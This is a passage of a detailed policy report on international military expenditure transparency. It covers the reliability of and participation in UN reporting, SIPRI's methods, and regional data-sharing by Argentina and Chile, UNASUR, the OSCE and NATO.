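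The columns for branches of the armed forces are even less reliable. France left the strategic forces column blank although it has nuclear weapons, while Thailand, which has none, entered 14.7 billion baht there because it treats its armed forces headquarters as strategic. Montenegro put its whole army under naval forces and explained this in a remark. A spreadsheet of the grids that left out the remarks would therefore be misleading.

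### Forces and funds outside the defence ministry

Governments also define their armed forces differently. Belarus used an older form with a column for paramilitary forces, where it reported 24 per cent of its declared spending, including the cost of its transport troops. The current standardized form has no such column, so a government that counts these forces must report them under another heading. Albania entered 23 per cent of its spending under "other military forces" without saying which ones. Mexico, whose navy has its own ministry, left the naval column of its simplified form blank, possibly because the defence ministry filled in the return alone.

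Japan's reported total depends on choices about what to count, which it discloses only in an explanatory remark. The total includes 32.4 billion yen from the Digital Agency's budget for defence ministry computer systems and 212.4 billion yen for Japan's share of the cost of stationing American forces in the country. It excludes 213.0 billion yen for reducing the effect that moving those forces has on local communities. Each choice may follow from how Japan keeps its accounts, but another government with the same spending could have reported a different total.

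Some military spending never passes through the accounts that officials use to fill in the form. According to the 2010 assessment, a state may pay for imported weapons from a fund fed by oil or mineral revenue, the army may run businesses or charge companies for protection, and officials may move money from another budget line without recording it. A general science budget may also fund military research without separating it from civilian work.

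Outsiders can rarely tell from the return itself whether a state has left out spending. Chile declared 0.1 per cent of its 2024 spending as procurement and construction. This could mean either that it bought almost nothing that year or that it paid for purchases from a fund outside the reported accounts. The figure gives an analyst a reason to check other documents, but does not show that anything is missing.

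### Planned spending, paid spending and the fiscal year

Governments have mixed budgeted and actual spending in their reports from the start. In May 1982, with the year less than half over, France sent its 1982 budget on a form headed "actual outlays". In 2025 Japan entered budget figures "for technical reasons", and Ireland warned that its figures for the year were not final. Belarus sent one grid for 2024 and another for 2025. The 2025 total is 25 per cent higher, but Belarus filed it in March 2025, when most of the money could only have been planned.

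In 2024, Czechia's parliament approved 151.2 billion korunas for the defence ministry, which paid out 159.0 billion, or 5.1 per cent more. The ministry also left 4.0 billion for long-term weapons projects unspent and carried the money forward. A government can therefore overspend its total budget while falling behind on equipment. If Japan's spending differed from its budget by the same percentage, the gap would be nearly 400 billion yen, more than it declared for research and development. One country's figures are little guide to the usual size of the gap, but they show that actual spending can differ from a published budget by more than a typical year's growth.

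"Fiscal year 2024" also covers different months in different countries. New Zealand's ran from July 2023 to June 2024 and Japan's from April 2024 to March 2025, so the two overlap by only three months. This hardly matters in peaceful years with low inflation, but it matters a great deal if a war starts between the two periods or prices double within a year, because a figure in current prices then depends on the months in which the money was spent.

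Of the three problems, timing is the easiest to fix, because a government usually knows when its fiscal year begins and whether it is sending a plan or final accounts. The 2010 assessment suggested adding current budgets and plans to the returns, so that readers could put later figures in context. Readers with both the planned and actual figures for a year could also see how well each government keeps to its budget.

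### Comparing UN returns with SIPRI's figures

For the 2010 assessment, SIPRI checked UN returns against other sources, including the data behind its own estimates. Governments most often left out military pensions, followed by support, administration and command, and then paramilitary forces. The assessment ranks these omissions but gives no counts or amounts, so it does not show how much spending the typical return left out. It does suggest that the gaps in the 2024 returns are long-standing.

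SIPRI builds its series differently from the UN. It sends governments a questionnaire that covers the current year's budget and actual spending for the three previous years. Because each questionnaire overlaps with the last, SIPRI can see when a government revises a figure or changes what it counts. SIPRI also consults budget documents, statistical offices, international organisations and experts on particular countries, and then chooses the series that best fits its definition. When a consistent series for one country fits the definition badly, SIPRI puts consistency over time first, which protects comparisons between years but makes comparisons between countries somewhat less reliable.

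This approach gives much wider coverage. SIPRI had reasonably authoritative figures for 148 of the 165 states in its database for 2007, and for 142 for 2008, while the UN was receiving about 74 returns a year. But SIPRI needed secondary sources for 28 states from 2007 to 2009. It makes independent estimates largely from official data, so it can more easily find a pension left out of a UN return than spending that a government has kept out of every document.

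SIPRI also looked at 90 states that had given the UN data for at most one fiscal year between 2002 and 2008, and recorded what each had published online.

| Military spending data available online | States |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| A single total | 25 |
| A basic or very basic breakdown | 21 |
| A fairly or very detailed breakdown | 16 |
| No regular armed forces | 6 |
| No established central government | 1 |

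If all these states had copied their published figures onto UN forms, participation would have risen sharply. But only the 16 with detailed breakdowns had clearly published enough to complete even the simplified form, and 25 could have given only a total. The UN would have gained many figures that nobody could adjust for pensions, paramilitary forces or prices.

### Participation before comparability

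SIPRI's 2022 guide for officials, by Wezeman and colleagues, accepts that trade-off by advising governments to report from their own accounts. The argument for doing so is strongest for trends, because returns based on an unusual definition can still show whether a country is building up its forces, provided the definition stays the same. SIPRI prefers consistency over time for the same reason. The wait for comparable accounts could also be indefinite, as the experts who worked on parities found.

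The UN has made reporting easier since 2002, when it introduced the simplified form, without a lasting gain in participation. It received an average of 74 returns a year from 2001 to 2009, and 62 by the time it published the 2025 report. Over roughly the same period, the more detailed standardized form fell from 69 per cent of returns to 37 per cent. These figures do not prove that the easier forms failed, because participation might have fallen further without them, but it is not clear that giving up comparability brought the promised participation.

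Figures that are not comparable can also do harm. A government that doesn't know a rival's total includes pensions may think the rival is far ahead and raise its own spending. A government can also still shrink its total by moving a programme to another ministry, which was the old Western objection. Comparability is harder to add later, because officials who have used a national definition for twenty years will not readily change it.

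The 2010 assessment raised the possibility of removing some items, questioning whether the UN still needed data on pensions, civil defence, paramilitary forces at home and domestic military assistance, which often matter little to other countries. The argument is good for pensions, since retired soldiers pose no military threat. It is weaker for paramilitary forces, which can free the army to fight elsewhere. Dropping either item would also make it harder to check what a government had included in its total. If each is reported on a separate line, readers can decide whether to count it.

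Putting participation first seems reasonable if the aim is to follow each country's trend, but inadequate if governments want to compare levels or agree limits. In either case, governments could easily make their figures much more comparable by stating whether their totals include pensions and paramilitary forces, whether the figures are planned or actual, and which months they cover. This doesn't require purchasing power parities, a new accounting system or an agreed definition. Yet only 16 of the 62 governments in the 2025 report added any explanatory remarks, and three of those, Montenegro, New Zealand and Uruguay, mentioned pensions.

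## Which states have reported and why most do not, 1981 to 2026

Participation was highest in 2002, when 81 governments, or 42 per cent of UN members, told the UN what they had spent on their armed forces. Several of the largest military spenders were missing from the list that the UN published in July 2025.

### How many governments report

The total for any year depends on the date of the count, because some governments report late. The United Nations' June 2011 report included 49 governments, but late returns brought that round to 67, according to Kelly's SIPRI survey of participation, *The reporting of military expenditure data to the United Nations*. In 2016 the United Nations had received 37 returns by late June, while Kelly, Lopes and Tian counted 49 for the whole year in *Transparency in military expenditure data*.

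The total also depends on whether nil returns are counted. Kelly's *The reporting of military expenditure data, 2001–10* puts the 2002 peak at 70 because it excludes 11 governments that sent nil returns. The UN and SIPRI figures below include nil returns.

| Round | Returns | Counting basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 to 1990 | 23 a year | Average |
| 1991 to 2000 | 32 a year | Average |
| 2002 | 81 | Whole round |
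| 2008 | 76 | Whole round |
| 2009 | 58 | Whole round |
| 2011 | 67 | Whole round |
| 2014 | 49 | To September 2014 |
| 2015 | 43 | To September 2015 |
| 2016 | 49 | Whole round |
| Fiscal year 2020 | 43 | To June 2022 |
| 2023 | 69 | 64 in the annual report, 5 later |
| 2024 | 58 or 60 | UN documents differ |
| 2025 | 66 | To February 2026 (62 in July 2025) |

For 2024, the United Nations reported 57 returns and three late ones, a total of 60, but UNODA put the total at 58 in February 2026. The discrepancy is too small to affect the trend. Participation fell by almost half between 2002 and 2015 and has since partly recovered. Counts from the same time of year show the recovery more clearly. They fell from 49 returns in June 2011 to 37 in June 2016, then rose to 62 in July 2025.

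Most governments that report do so irregularly. According to the United Nations' 2010 assessment, 124 of the 192 member states had reported at least once, but only 30 had reported every year from 2001 to 2009. These gaps make it harder to track a country's spending over time, which is where the returns should be most useful.

### The Eastern bloc and a change of purpose

During the Cold War, most returns came from Western governments. The UN puts the United States, Canada and Australia in the same regional group as Western Europe, and this group filed 333 of the 558 returns from 1981 to 2000. The African group filed 18. Romania was the only Eastern European state to report before 1990, and it sent four returns.

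The Eastern bloc stopped refusing to report as the Cold War ended. UNODA's history describes two texts on military budgets and openness that the General Assembly adopted at its 1989 session. Romania proposed one, a set of principles for cutting military budgets, which did not mention the reporting form. The Assembly adopted it by a vote over Western objections. Britain and the Soviet Union jointly wrote the other, which accepted the form and treated openness as a way to increase security. Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and the Soviet Union filed their first returns in 1990.

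Over the same years the Assembly gave the report a new purpose. In 1980 it had described reporting as a first step towards agreed cuts in spending. In 1991 it retitled its resolution "Transparency of military expenditures". In 1992 the Disarmament Commission agreed on guidelines for sharing objective military information. It wanted the UN to keep and improve both the spending report and the Register of Conventional Arms, in which governments declare their arms imports and exports. Since 1994 the Assembly has dealt with the spending report under "Objective information on military matters". By 2009 it was justifying the report as a way to build trust between states and help prevent conflict. The passage quoted in the 2010 assessment does not mention spending cuts.

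The new purpose gave every state a reason to report, whereas the old one had mainly concerned the great powers. Yet states filed only nine more returns a year in the 1990s than in the 1980s, and about eight of those came from Eastern Europe, where some governments had previously refused to report and other countries had not been independent. Elsewhere the change of purpose seems to have made little difference at first. The United States, for example, reported every year from 1981 to 1990 but then filed nothing until 1997.

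The form did not change with the purpose, and until 2011 it kept the design that experts had made for negotiating cuts.

### The outreach campaign

UNODA dates serious efforts to widen participation to the years after 1997, when the UN re-established its disarmament department. On 23 April 1998 the department met officials from NATO, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the American arms control agency. They recommended that the UN:

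- ask governments what prevented them from reporting;
- raise the profile of the system;
- give governments incentives to take part;
- remove technical obstacles;
- work more closely with similar international and regional systems.

The department then held regional workshops, where it explained the system and showed officials how to complete the form. Participants also discussed a shorter form, which the General Assembly adopted in 2002.

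Participation was already rising quickly by then. The country tables in the 2010 assessment show 28 returns in 1998 and 40 in 2000. The total reached 61 in 2001 and 81 in 2002. Africa, Asia and Latin America supplied 16 of the 19 additional returns in the tables for 2002, as one would expect if regional workshops were persuading governments that had rarely reported.

### Whether simpler forms helped

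Kelly reports that the UN's experts attributed the high response rates of 2002 to 2008 mainly to the outreach and the simplified form. Because the UN pursued both at about the same time, nobody can separate their effects exactly, but the timing suggests that outreach mattered more. The number of returns almost tripled between 1998 and 2002, and Kelly counts no simplified returns before 2003.

| Form | 2002 | 2003 | 2008 | 2009 | 2015 | July 2025 |
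|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized | 70 | 54 | 53 | 42 | 27 | 23 |
| Simplified | None recorded | 10 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 23 |
| Single-figure | Not yet available | Not yet available | Not yet available | Not yet available | Not yet available | 7 |
| Nil | 11 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Other format | | | | | | 1 |
| Total | 81 | 75 | 76 | 58 | 43 | 62 |

When simplified returns first appeared in 2003, the number of standardized returns fell by 16 and the total fell by six. At least some governments probably switched from the longer form to the shorter one.

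The simplified form also seems to have brought in few newcomers. Of the 23 governments that used it in 2025, all but Bangladesh and South Korea had reported at least once by 2000, before the form existed. Even Sweden, an early supporter of the original table, used the simplified form in 2025, although it knew how to complete the standardized form and was still using it in 2014.

There is some evidence that the simplified form helped. India, which had never reported by July 2010, sent a simplified return in 2014, according to Kelly's survey for that year. Some of the governments that switched forms might also have stopped reporting if the UN had offered only the longer one. The simplified form may therefore have kept governments in the system, but it is unlikely to have caused the rise to 81.

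Later changes made reporting easier still. In 2007 the resolution's sponsors asked for a group of experts, partly because readers had no convenient way to compare the data. The group met in 2010 and 2011 but worked mainly on updating and simplifying the forms. It also designed a format for nil returns and gave the report its present name. In the first round after the group reported, returns fell from 67 to 49.

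Online filing was evidently convenient for governments that had already decided to report, but it did not reverse the decline either. The United Nations reported in 2017 that the share of reporting governments using its online tool rose from 24 per cent in 2013 to 80 per cent in 2016, while the number of returns fell from 56 to 49.

The single-figure form requires the least information. The UN's 2017 list of returns has no column for it, but SIPRI's 2022 guide describes it, so the UN introduced it between those years. All seven governments that used it in 2025 had reported in some form by 2010. Four of them (Guatemala, Honduras, Israel and Malaysia) were missing from both the 2015 and 2017 lists, and the new form may have helped bring them back. Luxembourg had used the standardized form in 2015, so its move to a single figure gave readers less detail without adding a participant.

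### The decline after 2008 and the partial recovery

From 2011 the UN could no longer hold its regional workshops, which UNODA says had been achieving less and less. The end of the workshops may have helped to keep participation low, but it cannot explain why the decline began, because the first large drop came in 2009, when the number of returns fell from 76 to 58. All five regional groups submitted fewer returns that year, including the Western group, which submitted five fewer.

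A second group of experts met for a total of three weeks in 2016 and 2017. According to the United Nations, the experts were concerned about declining participation. They recommended a better database and, if money was available, a return to regional outreach, but proposed no further changes to the form. This was a sensible change of emphasis after 15 years in which the UN had mostly tried to make the form easier.

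Tian's *Overview* noted that participation kept falling in 2019, and by June 2022 only 43 governments had reported their spending for 2020. Three months later, SIPRI used money from a UN trust fund to publish its practical guide and sample returns for most countries. The next round, in 2023, produced 69 returns, the most since 2008.

The guide may have helped, because officials have much less to do when they have a worked example for their own country. But the single-figure form was also available by then, so it is again hard to separate the effect of practical help from that of a simpler form. The number fell from 69 to about 60 in 2024, then rose to 66 in 2025, when UNODA and SIPRI held an online workshop for more than 40 representatives of governments and regional organisations.

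### The missing governments

The list of July 2025 contains no return from the United States, China, Russia, India or the United Kingdom. All five had reported before.

| Government | Returns, 1981 to 2000 | Returns, 2001 to July 2010 | Reported at least as late as |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 9 | 2015 |
| China | 0 | 3 | 2010 |
| Russia (Soviet Union until 1991) | 5 | 10 | 2015 |
| India | 0 | 0 | 2014 |
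| United Kingdom | 19 | 10 | 2017 |

The years in the last column come from Kelly's surveys and the UN's 2017 list. Any of the five governments may have reported again before 2025, so these years may not be when they stopped. Four more governments sent returns between July 2025 and February 2026, so a government missing from the July list may only have been late.

Britain missed only one year between 1981 and 2010, so it clearly had the figures and the staff to report them. Russia reported every year from 2001 to 2010, which suggests that great powers do not always regard such reporting as too sensitive. In 2015, however, Russia used the simplified form and so disclosed less than the longer form requires.

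When a large spender does not report, other states lose more if it publishes only a total for its defence spending, because a completed UN form could be the best breakdown available. If it already publishes a detailed defence budget, its UN return adds convenience more than information. The absence of the largest spenders also gives their rivals and neighbours less reason to report, since they would get no comparable figure from the country they worry about most.

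Canada, Denmark, Norway and Poland were also missing in July 2025, although each had filed at least ten returns by 2000.

The other large gap is regional. The next table groups the July 2025 returns by the regions that SIPRI used for 2015.

| Region | Member states | Returns, September 2015 | Returns, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 48 | 27 | 37 |
| Americas | 35 | 9 | 11 |
| Asia and Oceania | 42 | 5 | 9 |
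| Middle East | 14 | 1 | 4 |
| Africa | 54 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 193 | 43 | 62 |

More than half of the increase came from Europe, where 77 per cent of states reported in 2025. Africa's only return was a nil return from Liberia.

Liberia's and Kuwait's nil returns are odd because both countries have armed forces. Tunisia, which also has armed forces, did the same in 2010 but gave SIPRI figures for its military spending. Kelly defines a nil return as a form sent back with no data on it, usually by a country without regular forces, so a government could file one without claiming that it had spent nothing. Kuwait and Liberia may have sent back empty forms, or an official may have chosen the wrong form.

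Nil returns also make participation look better than it is. In the July 2025 report, eight governments filed nil returns and 54, or 28 per cent of the UN's members, gave information about actual spending. A nil return from Andorra or Iceland is accurate and useful, but other states learn nothing from one filed by a country with an army.

### Secrecy

Secrecy about total military spending cannot explain why most states do not report to the UN. Wezeman and colleagues found that 152 of the 168 states for which SIPRI estimated spending in 2021 published their military budgets in official sources, more than twice the number that have reported to the UN in any recent round.

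Governments may still want to protect the details of their military spending. In 2010, many governments that rarely or never reported to the UN published only a total at home. The single-figure form lets them report only a total to the UN too, but the few governments that used it in 2025 had all reported before. If reluctance to reveal details had been the main obstacle, the form should have attracted more newcomers.

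A government can also report while keeping part of its spending secret. Since 1958 a Chilean law has set aside money from copper exports for weapons, and by 2016 it set aside 10 per cent of export revenue and at least 180 million dollars a year. Kelly and colleagues explain that Chile kept the law classified until December 2016, yet the country had sent the UN 11 returns by 1999.

A government that discloses more about its military spending at home does not necessarily report it to the UN. Sudan's budgets contained no defence figures from 2006 to 2014 but included them again in 2015 and 2016. Yet neither Sudan nor any other African government reported to the UN in 2016.

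### Capacity and the form itself

Some governments may lack the staff or records to complete a return. The 2010 assessment found the strongest evidence for this in sub-Saharan Africa. SIPRI had found that several countries there controlled their military budgets weakly, involved parliaments little and spent much outside the budget. For 30 of the region's 46 states, SIPRI could not obtain official figures directly for at least one year between 2007 and 2009.

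IPS, a news agency, reported a SIPRI finding that sub-Saharan countries had been consistent in reporting their military spending, and a SIPRI researcher named Burkina Faso, Ghana and Namibia among the more transparent ones. Burkina Faso sent the UN seven returns between 2001 and July 2010, and reported again in 2014 and 2015. South Africa is wealthier and could clearly have reported too, but it sent the UN nothing from 2002 to 2007, even though it published a very detailed defence budget and regularly answered SIPRI's questionnaire.

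Lack of capacity is an even weaker explanation for Europe. According to Kelly, the share of European states reporting fell from 81 per cent in 2013 to 58 per cent in 2014, although the 2014 figure covers returns only up to September. These governments could still add up their defence budgets in 2014.

The form itself has also discouraged governments from reporting. The experts of 2010 and 2011 thought that its complexity and poor fit with national accounts might explain low participation in some regions. Wezeman and colleagues examined the budgets of nearly 150 countries and found none that used the standardized form's terms and structure. Many of the form's lines are irrelevant to a small state without an arms industry.

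But governments no longer have to use it, and SIPRI's experience also suggests that the problem goes beyond the UN form, because governments were becoming less willing to answer SIPRI's requests as well. The response rate for SIPRI's simpler questionnaire fell from 40 per cent in 2001 to 31 per cent in 2010, and participation in the UN report also fell late in that decade.

### Little to gain

The remaining explanation is that governments give reporting low priority because they see little benefit in it. Kelly concludes that many states are able to report but lack the political commitment to do so every year. The 2010 assessment also gives low priority as a more likely reason than absolute secrecy. Reporting takes an official's time, and a government that skips a year faces no obvious consequence.

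The same assessment noted that many non-reporting states were more willing to give their military spending figures to the IMF and the World Bank. It suggested that the figures may be less sensitive there because both institutions treat them as a financial matter, and that a government may receive a direct budgetary benefit for supplying them. The UN offers no such benefit. This may matter more to developing countries, because the aid promised in the original plan to cut military budgets never came.

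This explanation fits the evidence better than the others. It accounts for governments that publish their budgets but do not send them to the UN, for those that report only in some years, and for the sharp rise in reporting when UN officials were actively asking for it. But it is hard to test, because "low priority" can describe almost any failure to report. The assessment based its view on patterns in the data and said that understanding the obstacles properly would require a field survey.

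The reasons for not reporting probably differ between groups of states. Weak budgeting may be a barrier in parts of Africa, and secrecy may be one in a few countries that publish nothing. Lack of interest seems a more plausible reason in most of Europe and the Americas. The evidence is thinnest for the largest spenders, whose earlier returns show that they could report but do not explain why they did not report in 2025.

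### A report that stands alone

In July 2026 the Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters offered another reason for the decline. It said that confidence-building measures tend to lose participants when they are not part of a broader framework, and discussed the changing participation in the military spending report as an example (United Nations, *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters*, 2026). The Board contrasted the report with the Register of Conventional Arms, which it thought had stayed useful partly because governments could coordinate their returns with their reports under the Arms Trade Treaty.

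The argument makes sense for a government deciding how to use its officials' time. If one set of figures meets several obligations, sending it to the UN takes little extra work. A treaty can also bring regular meetings where other governments notice who has not reported.

The history of the two UN systems supports the Board only in part. In 2015 Kelly found that reporting to the arms register was also falling, so its connection with other agreements had not protected it. The spending report was most closely tied to a broader framework in the 1980s, when the UN was trying to negotiate cuts in military budgets, but that decade had the fewest returns. The connection helped to keep out the Eastern bloc, which wanted cuts first, so a broader framework helps only if the governments concerned support it.

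The Board recognised the related danger that a measure that depends on an agreement becomes weak if states abandon the agreement. Its findings are provisional, and it plans to complete its recommendations in June 2027. It is also considering confidence-building measures for AI, so its advice could affect any proposal for an AI spending report.

In 2026 UNODA moved to publishing returns only in its online database, which automatically adds those filed through the online tool. This should make late returns easier to find. But because the database changes with each new return, it does not give readers a fixed list of who had reported by a certain date, as the Secretary-General's annual report did. The General Assembly has asked for a yearly note to member states listing the returns received. These notes could provide that record if UNODA also makes them public and dates each count.

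## Common accounting among smaller groups of states, 1990 to 2026

The UN asks 193 governments to report their military spending, but most of them have little reason to care what most of the others spent. A government has more reason to care about the spending of a neighbour it nearly fought, or of an ally that is supposed to share the cost of defence. Since 1990, four smaller groups have exchanged spending figures for their own purposes: Argentina and Chile, the twelve countries of South America, the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), and NATO.

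A common method was worth having because estimates of the same country's defence spending could differ widely. For Peru in 2001, the UN had a figure of 1.9 billion soles, the IMF had 2.7 billion, and the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London had 3.2 billion. *Metodología para la comparación de los gastos militares* (2005), a report by the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (CEPAL in Spanish, ECLAC in English), gives these totals and attributes the gap mostly to differences in method. The UN figure was about 40 per cent lower than the London institute's, so a neighbouring state's view of Peru's spending would have depended on which source it used.

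### What Argentina and Chile agreed to count

Argentina and Chile nearly went to war in 1978 over islands at the southern tip of the continent. They signed a peace treaty in 1984 and settled most of their remaining border disputes in the 1990s. From 1995 their foreign and defence officials met in a joint security committee, which proposed in July 1998 that the two countries measure their defence spending in the same way. The governments asked ECLAC to devise a method and paid for the work. ECLAC began in late 1999 and published *A common standardized methodology for the measurement of defence spending* in 2001.

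In a joint paper of December 1999, the governments defined defence as activities that safeguard national sovereignty, with external security as the goal, which excluded spending on internal security. They also agreed to count everything in the budget of a defence ministry or the armed forces, unless the country omitting an item could show that it served another purpose. The UN has no such rule, so a government can omit an item from its return without explaining why.

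ECLAC proposed three totals, each covering more spending than the last. The figures below are annual averages for 1996 to 1998, in current dollars and as a share of GDP.

| Level | What it covers | Argentina | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1, basic | Defence ministry spending after adjustments | 2,270 million (0.79%) | 1,293 million (1.79%) |
| G2, extended | G1 plus net military pensions | 3,152 million (1.10%) | 1,916 million (2.65%) |
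| G3, total | G2 plus arms industry, research and other defence activities, where data existed | 3,191 million (1.11%) | 1,921 million (2.66%) |

ECLAC calculated the basic total by adjusting, item by item, the defence figures that Argentina and Chile already sent to the IMF. It removed spending on Chile's national police and detectives, who came under the defence ministry, and on Argentina's coast guard. It added Argentina's spending on military training and health care, which the country's accounts recorded under education and health. ECLAC notes that Chile proposed a longer list of exclusions than Argentina, including the bodies that ran civil aviation and merchant shipping.

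The third level, which covered arms industries and research, added only 39 million dollars for Argentina and 5 million for Chile. These totals are incomplete because ECLAC could find only partial data. Arms factories also sold much of their output to the forces, so adding their sales to the defence budget risked counting the same money twice. In its 2005 report, the commission concluded that most countries need not attempt the third level.

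### Secret funds, pensions and currencies

Chile's copper fund for weapons was the hardest item to measure because what the forces bought with it was secret. ECLAC therefore counted the fund's income, which the state copper company published in its accounts, instead of its spending. The fund received 226 million dollars in 1996, 275 million in 1997 and 215 million in 1998, which together made up about 18 per cent of Chile's basic total over the three years.

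This was a sensible way around the secrecy, but it broke ECLAC's rule of counting only money paid out. Chile's defence white paper, *Libro de la Defensa Nacional de Chile* (2002), acknowledges that the transfers did not match each year's spending, because the forces could carry balances forward. Chile also classed all of the fund's spending as military equipment, although some of it went on construction, running costs and interest. Argentina therefore learned roughly how much money was available for weapons, but not what Chile was buying or when.

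ECLAC added only the net cost of pensions to the basic total. Personnel spending in that total already included each state's contributions as an employer and the deductions from soldiers' pay, so adding whole pensions would have counted that money twice. Adding the net cost raised Argentina's total by 39 per cent and Chile's by 48 per cent.

The two countries also placed their pension funds under different ministries, Argentina's under defence and Chile's under labour. If ECLAC had counted pensions only where a defence ministry was responsible for them, Argentina would have appeared to spend 2.4 times as much as Chile. With pensions counted for both countries, the ratio was 1.6.

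ECLAC did not try to build military price indexes or purchasing-power parities. It gave the results in current dollars because three years was a short period, economists could not easily agree on price adjustments, and one country had a fixed exchange rate while the other's was flexible. It thought constant dollars might suit comparisons over about ten years. Argentina had fixed its peso at one dollar, so if that rate overvalued the peso, the dollar figures overstated the soldiers and supplies its spending paid for. The shares of GDP avoid this problem because spending and GDP are measured in the same currency.

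Each government could find something worrying in the results, because Argentina spent more money on defence while Chile spent more than twice as large a share of its GDP. Both comparisons are valid, but share of GDP is a better measure of the burden on an economy than of military strength.

A different definition would also have changed the totals. For the same three years, the SIPRI figures that ECLAC reprints put Argentina's average spending at about 4.0 billion pesos, roughly a quarter more than ECLAC's own widest total. SIPRI includes paramilitary forces, which probably explains part of the difference.

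### Trying to repeat the exercise

CEPAL reported in 2005 that both governments were still using the method and that they had asked for a second study in 2004. It is unclear how long they continued to use the method after 2005.

Chile and Peru began an exercise on the same model in 2001, with their presidents' backing, but it did not produce a satisfactory result. The two countries still disagreed about their sea border, and in 2008 Peru took the dispute to the International Court of Justice. The method had been tested and Chile had experience using it, but Chile and Peru seem to have lacked the trust that Argentina and Chile had built up before starting theirs.

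CEPAL was cautious about extending the method. It described standardized measurement as mainly suited to a few countries, usually two or three, and said that the close involvement of both governments would be hard to repeat. It also saw a problem of definition, because armies in the Andean countries fought guerrillas and drug traffickers, and no international reporting system separated that work from external defence. Argentina and Chile could exclude internal security by leaving out a few police forces and agencies, but Colombia would have had to separate its army's internal security work from external defence.

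### A register for South America

The Union of South American Nations (UNASUR) set out to record the military spending of all twelve of its members. Its defence council adopted a common method, and a study centre in Buenos Aires collected the figures. The resulting register gave each country's total and divided spending into a few broad types, such as personnel and investment, so it required far less detail than the UN's standardized form.

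Only six governments contributed information at first, and it took further diplomacy to bring in the others, according to Seed Daily's *S America aims for transparent arms deals*. Ministers then had to decide how much of the information to make public. Seed Daily also reported that it was unclear whether UNASUR planned an independent audit.

The register's first edition, published in 2012, covered 2006 to 2010. MercoPress' *Unasur defence spending one of the lowest in the world* (2012) reported that members had spent 126 billion dollars over the five years. Getting returns from all twelve governments was an achievement, given that only about a third of UN members have reported in recent rounds. Because the register covered several past years at once, it was also more useful for following trends than an occasional UN return.

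The meaning of those trends is less clear. DefenceTalk's *South America doubled military spending in five years* gives totals of 17.6 billion dollars in 2006 and 33.2 billion in 2010, while spending stayed at an average of 0.91 per cent of GDP. The region's economies must therefore have grown almost as fast in dollar terms as its military budgets. Some of that growth was real, and some came from inflation and stronger currencies. The register's conclusion that the figures showed no arms race may be right, but a stable regional average is weak evidence for it, because two rivals could arm against each other while larger neighbours held the average down.

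The definition was probably also narrow. CEPAL cites the London institute's estimate that Latin America and the Caribbean spent 1.69 per cent of GDP on defence in 2002. The years and countries differ, but that estimate included pensions and some paramilitary forces. Leaving out such items could explain much of the gap.

The register lapsed when political cooperation within UNASUR broke down. In April 2018, six members, including Argentina, Brazil and Chile, suspended their participation after a dispute over the organisation's leadership and deep disagreements about Venezuela. Most members then left. Defence ministries could still add up their budgets, but no regional body was collecting the results.

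### The OSCE's exchange of plans and budgets

European states, the Soviet Union, the United States and Canada adopted the Vienna Document in 1990. Its confidence-building measures include inspections and advance notice of large military exercises, and its members have revised it several times, most recently in 2011. The commitments are politically binding, but no court can enforce them.

The document requires each state to send the others information about its defence planning every year, within three months of approving its military budget. The information covers:

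- defence policy and the planned size, structure and equipment of the forces;
- what the state spent in the previous fiscal year;
- the budget for the coming year;
- less detailed estimates for later years, up to five years ahead, if the state has them.

The document uses the spending categories of the UN's 1980 form. The OSCE therefore didn't need to invent a method, but its members took on the form's old problems with pensions, paramilitary forces and national accounts. The exchange improves on the UN report by showing states a plan first and the actual spending later, and states are supposed to explain differences between the two. They may also ask one another about the figures. Inspectors can check troops and equipment under other parts of the document, but they have no right to audit budgets.

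Compliance is hard to judge from outside because governments send the returns to one another and do not publish them as a regular series. The OSCE reminds states that are late, which probably helps, but it can't penalise them. A European government that has completed its OSCE return has also done most of the work for the UN one, which may help explain Europe's higher participation in UN reporting.

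The exchange has worked poorly since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia had already blocked attempts to modernise the Vienna Document, and by 2023 it had stopped taking part in the information exchanges. The document remains in force, and other states still apply it. But most of the remaining participants in Europe are allies or partners of one another, and the exchange no longer includes Russia, whose budget they most want to understand.

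### NATO's definition and its targets

NATO has had an agreed definition of defence spending since the early 1950s. It covers what a national government pays to meet the needs of its own armed forces, its allies' forces or the alliance. It includes military pensions and research on equipment that never goes into production, but excludes civil defence. Spending on police, border guards and other forces counts only in proportion to the personnel who have military training and equipment and could realistically deploy abroad under military command.

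CEPAL notes that the International Institute for Strategic Studies uses NATO's definition of military expenditure and that SIPRI based its own definition on it. NATO's definition has therefore shaped many of the figures that researchers quote for countries that never agreed to it.

Members fill in NATO's returns because the alliance uses them. NATO staff work with defence ministries on the figures and publish them for every member with armed forces. The figures can differ considerably from national budgets. In 2014, members spending less than 2 per cent of GDP on defence agreed to move towards that level within a decade. A share of GDP needs no currency conversion, so it is well suited to testing whether members carry a fair share of the burden.

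A spending target also gives governments a reason to count more items as military expenditure. In 2015, when Britain was close to the 2 per cent target, its government began including war pensions and some contributions to UN peacekeeping. NATO's rules allowed this, but it raised Britain's reported total without adding to its forces. Negotiations on cutting budgets would instead tempt governments to leave items out.

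The next target, which NATO leaders set at The Hague in June 2025, made this temptation stronger. They committed to spending 5 per cent of GDP by 2035 on defence and on what they called "defence- and security-related" needs. At least 3.5 per cent is to go on core defence, using the agreed definition. Up to 1.5 per cent can go on protecting critical infrastructure and networks, preparing civilians for emergencies, supporting innovation and strengthening the arms industry.

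This second category can make up 30 per cent of the target, and it is defined much more loosely. A stronger bridge may carry tanks, but it mostly carries cars and lorries. Italian ministers discussed counting a planned bridge to Sicily towards the target. A government could make a similar case for a national computing centre that defends networks and trains AI models for industry. The leaders' declaration lists purposes without saying how much of a mixed project should count, so two governments could record the same project differently in good faith.

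The damage is limited as long as NATO reports the two parts separately, because readers can then use the core figure and treat the rest as an indication of policy. A combined figure of 5 per cent would not show military capability and could not be compared with older totals.

### What made the difference

| | Argentina and Chile | South American register | OSCE exchange | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
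| States | 2 | 12 | 57 | 32 |
| Obligation | Agreement between the two governments | Decision of a regional defence council | Politically binding | Political commitment to a target |
| Common definition | Negotiated item by item | Common method with broad categories | UN categories | Detailed since the 1950s, with a looser category added in 2025 |
| Technical help | ECLAC | UNASUR's own study centre | Little on accounting | NATO staff |
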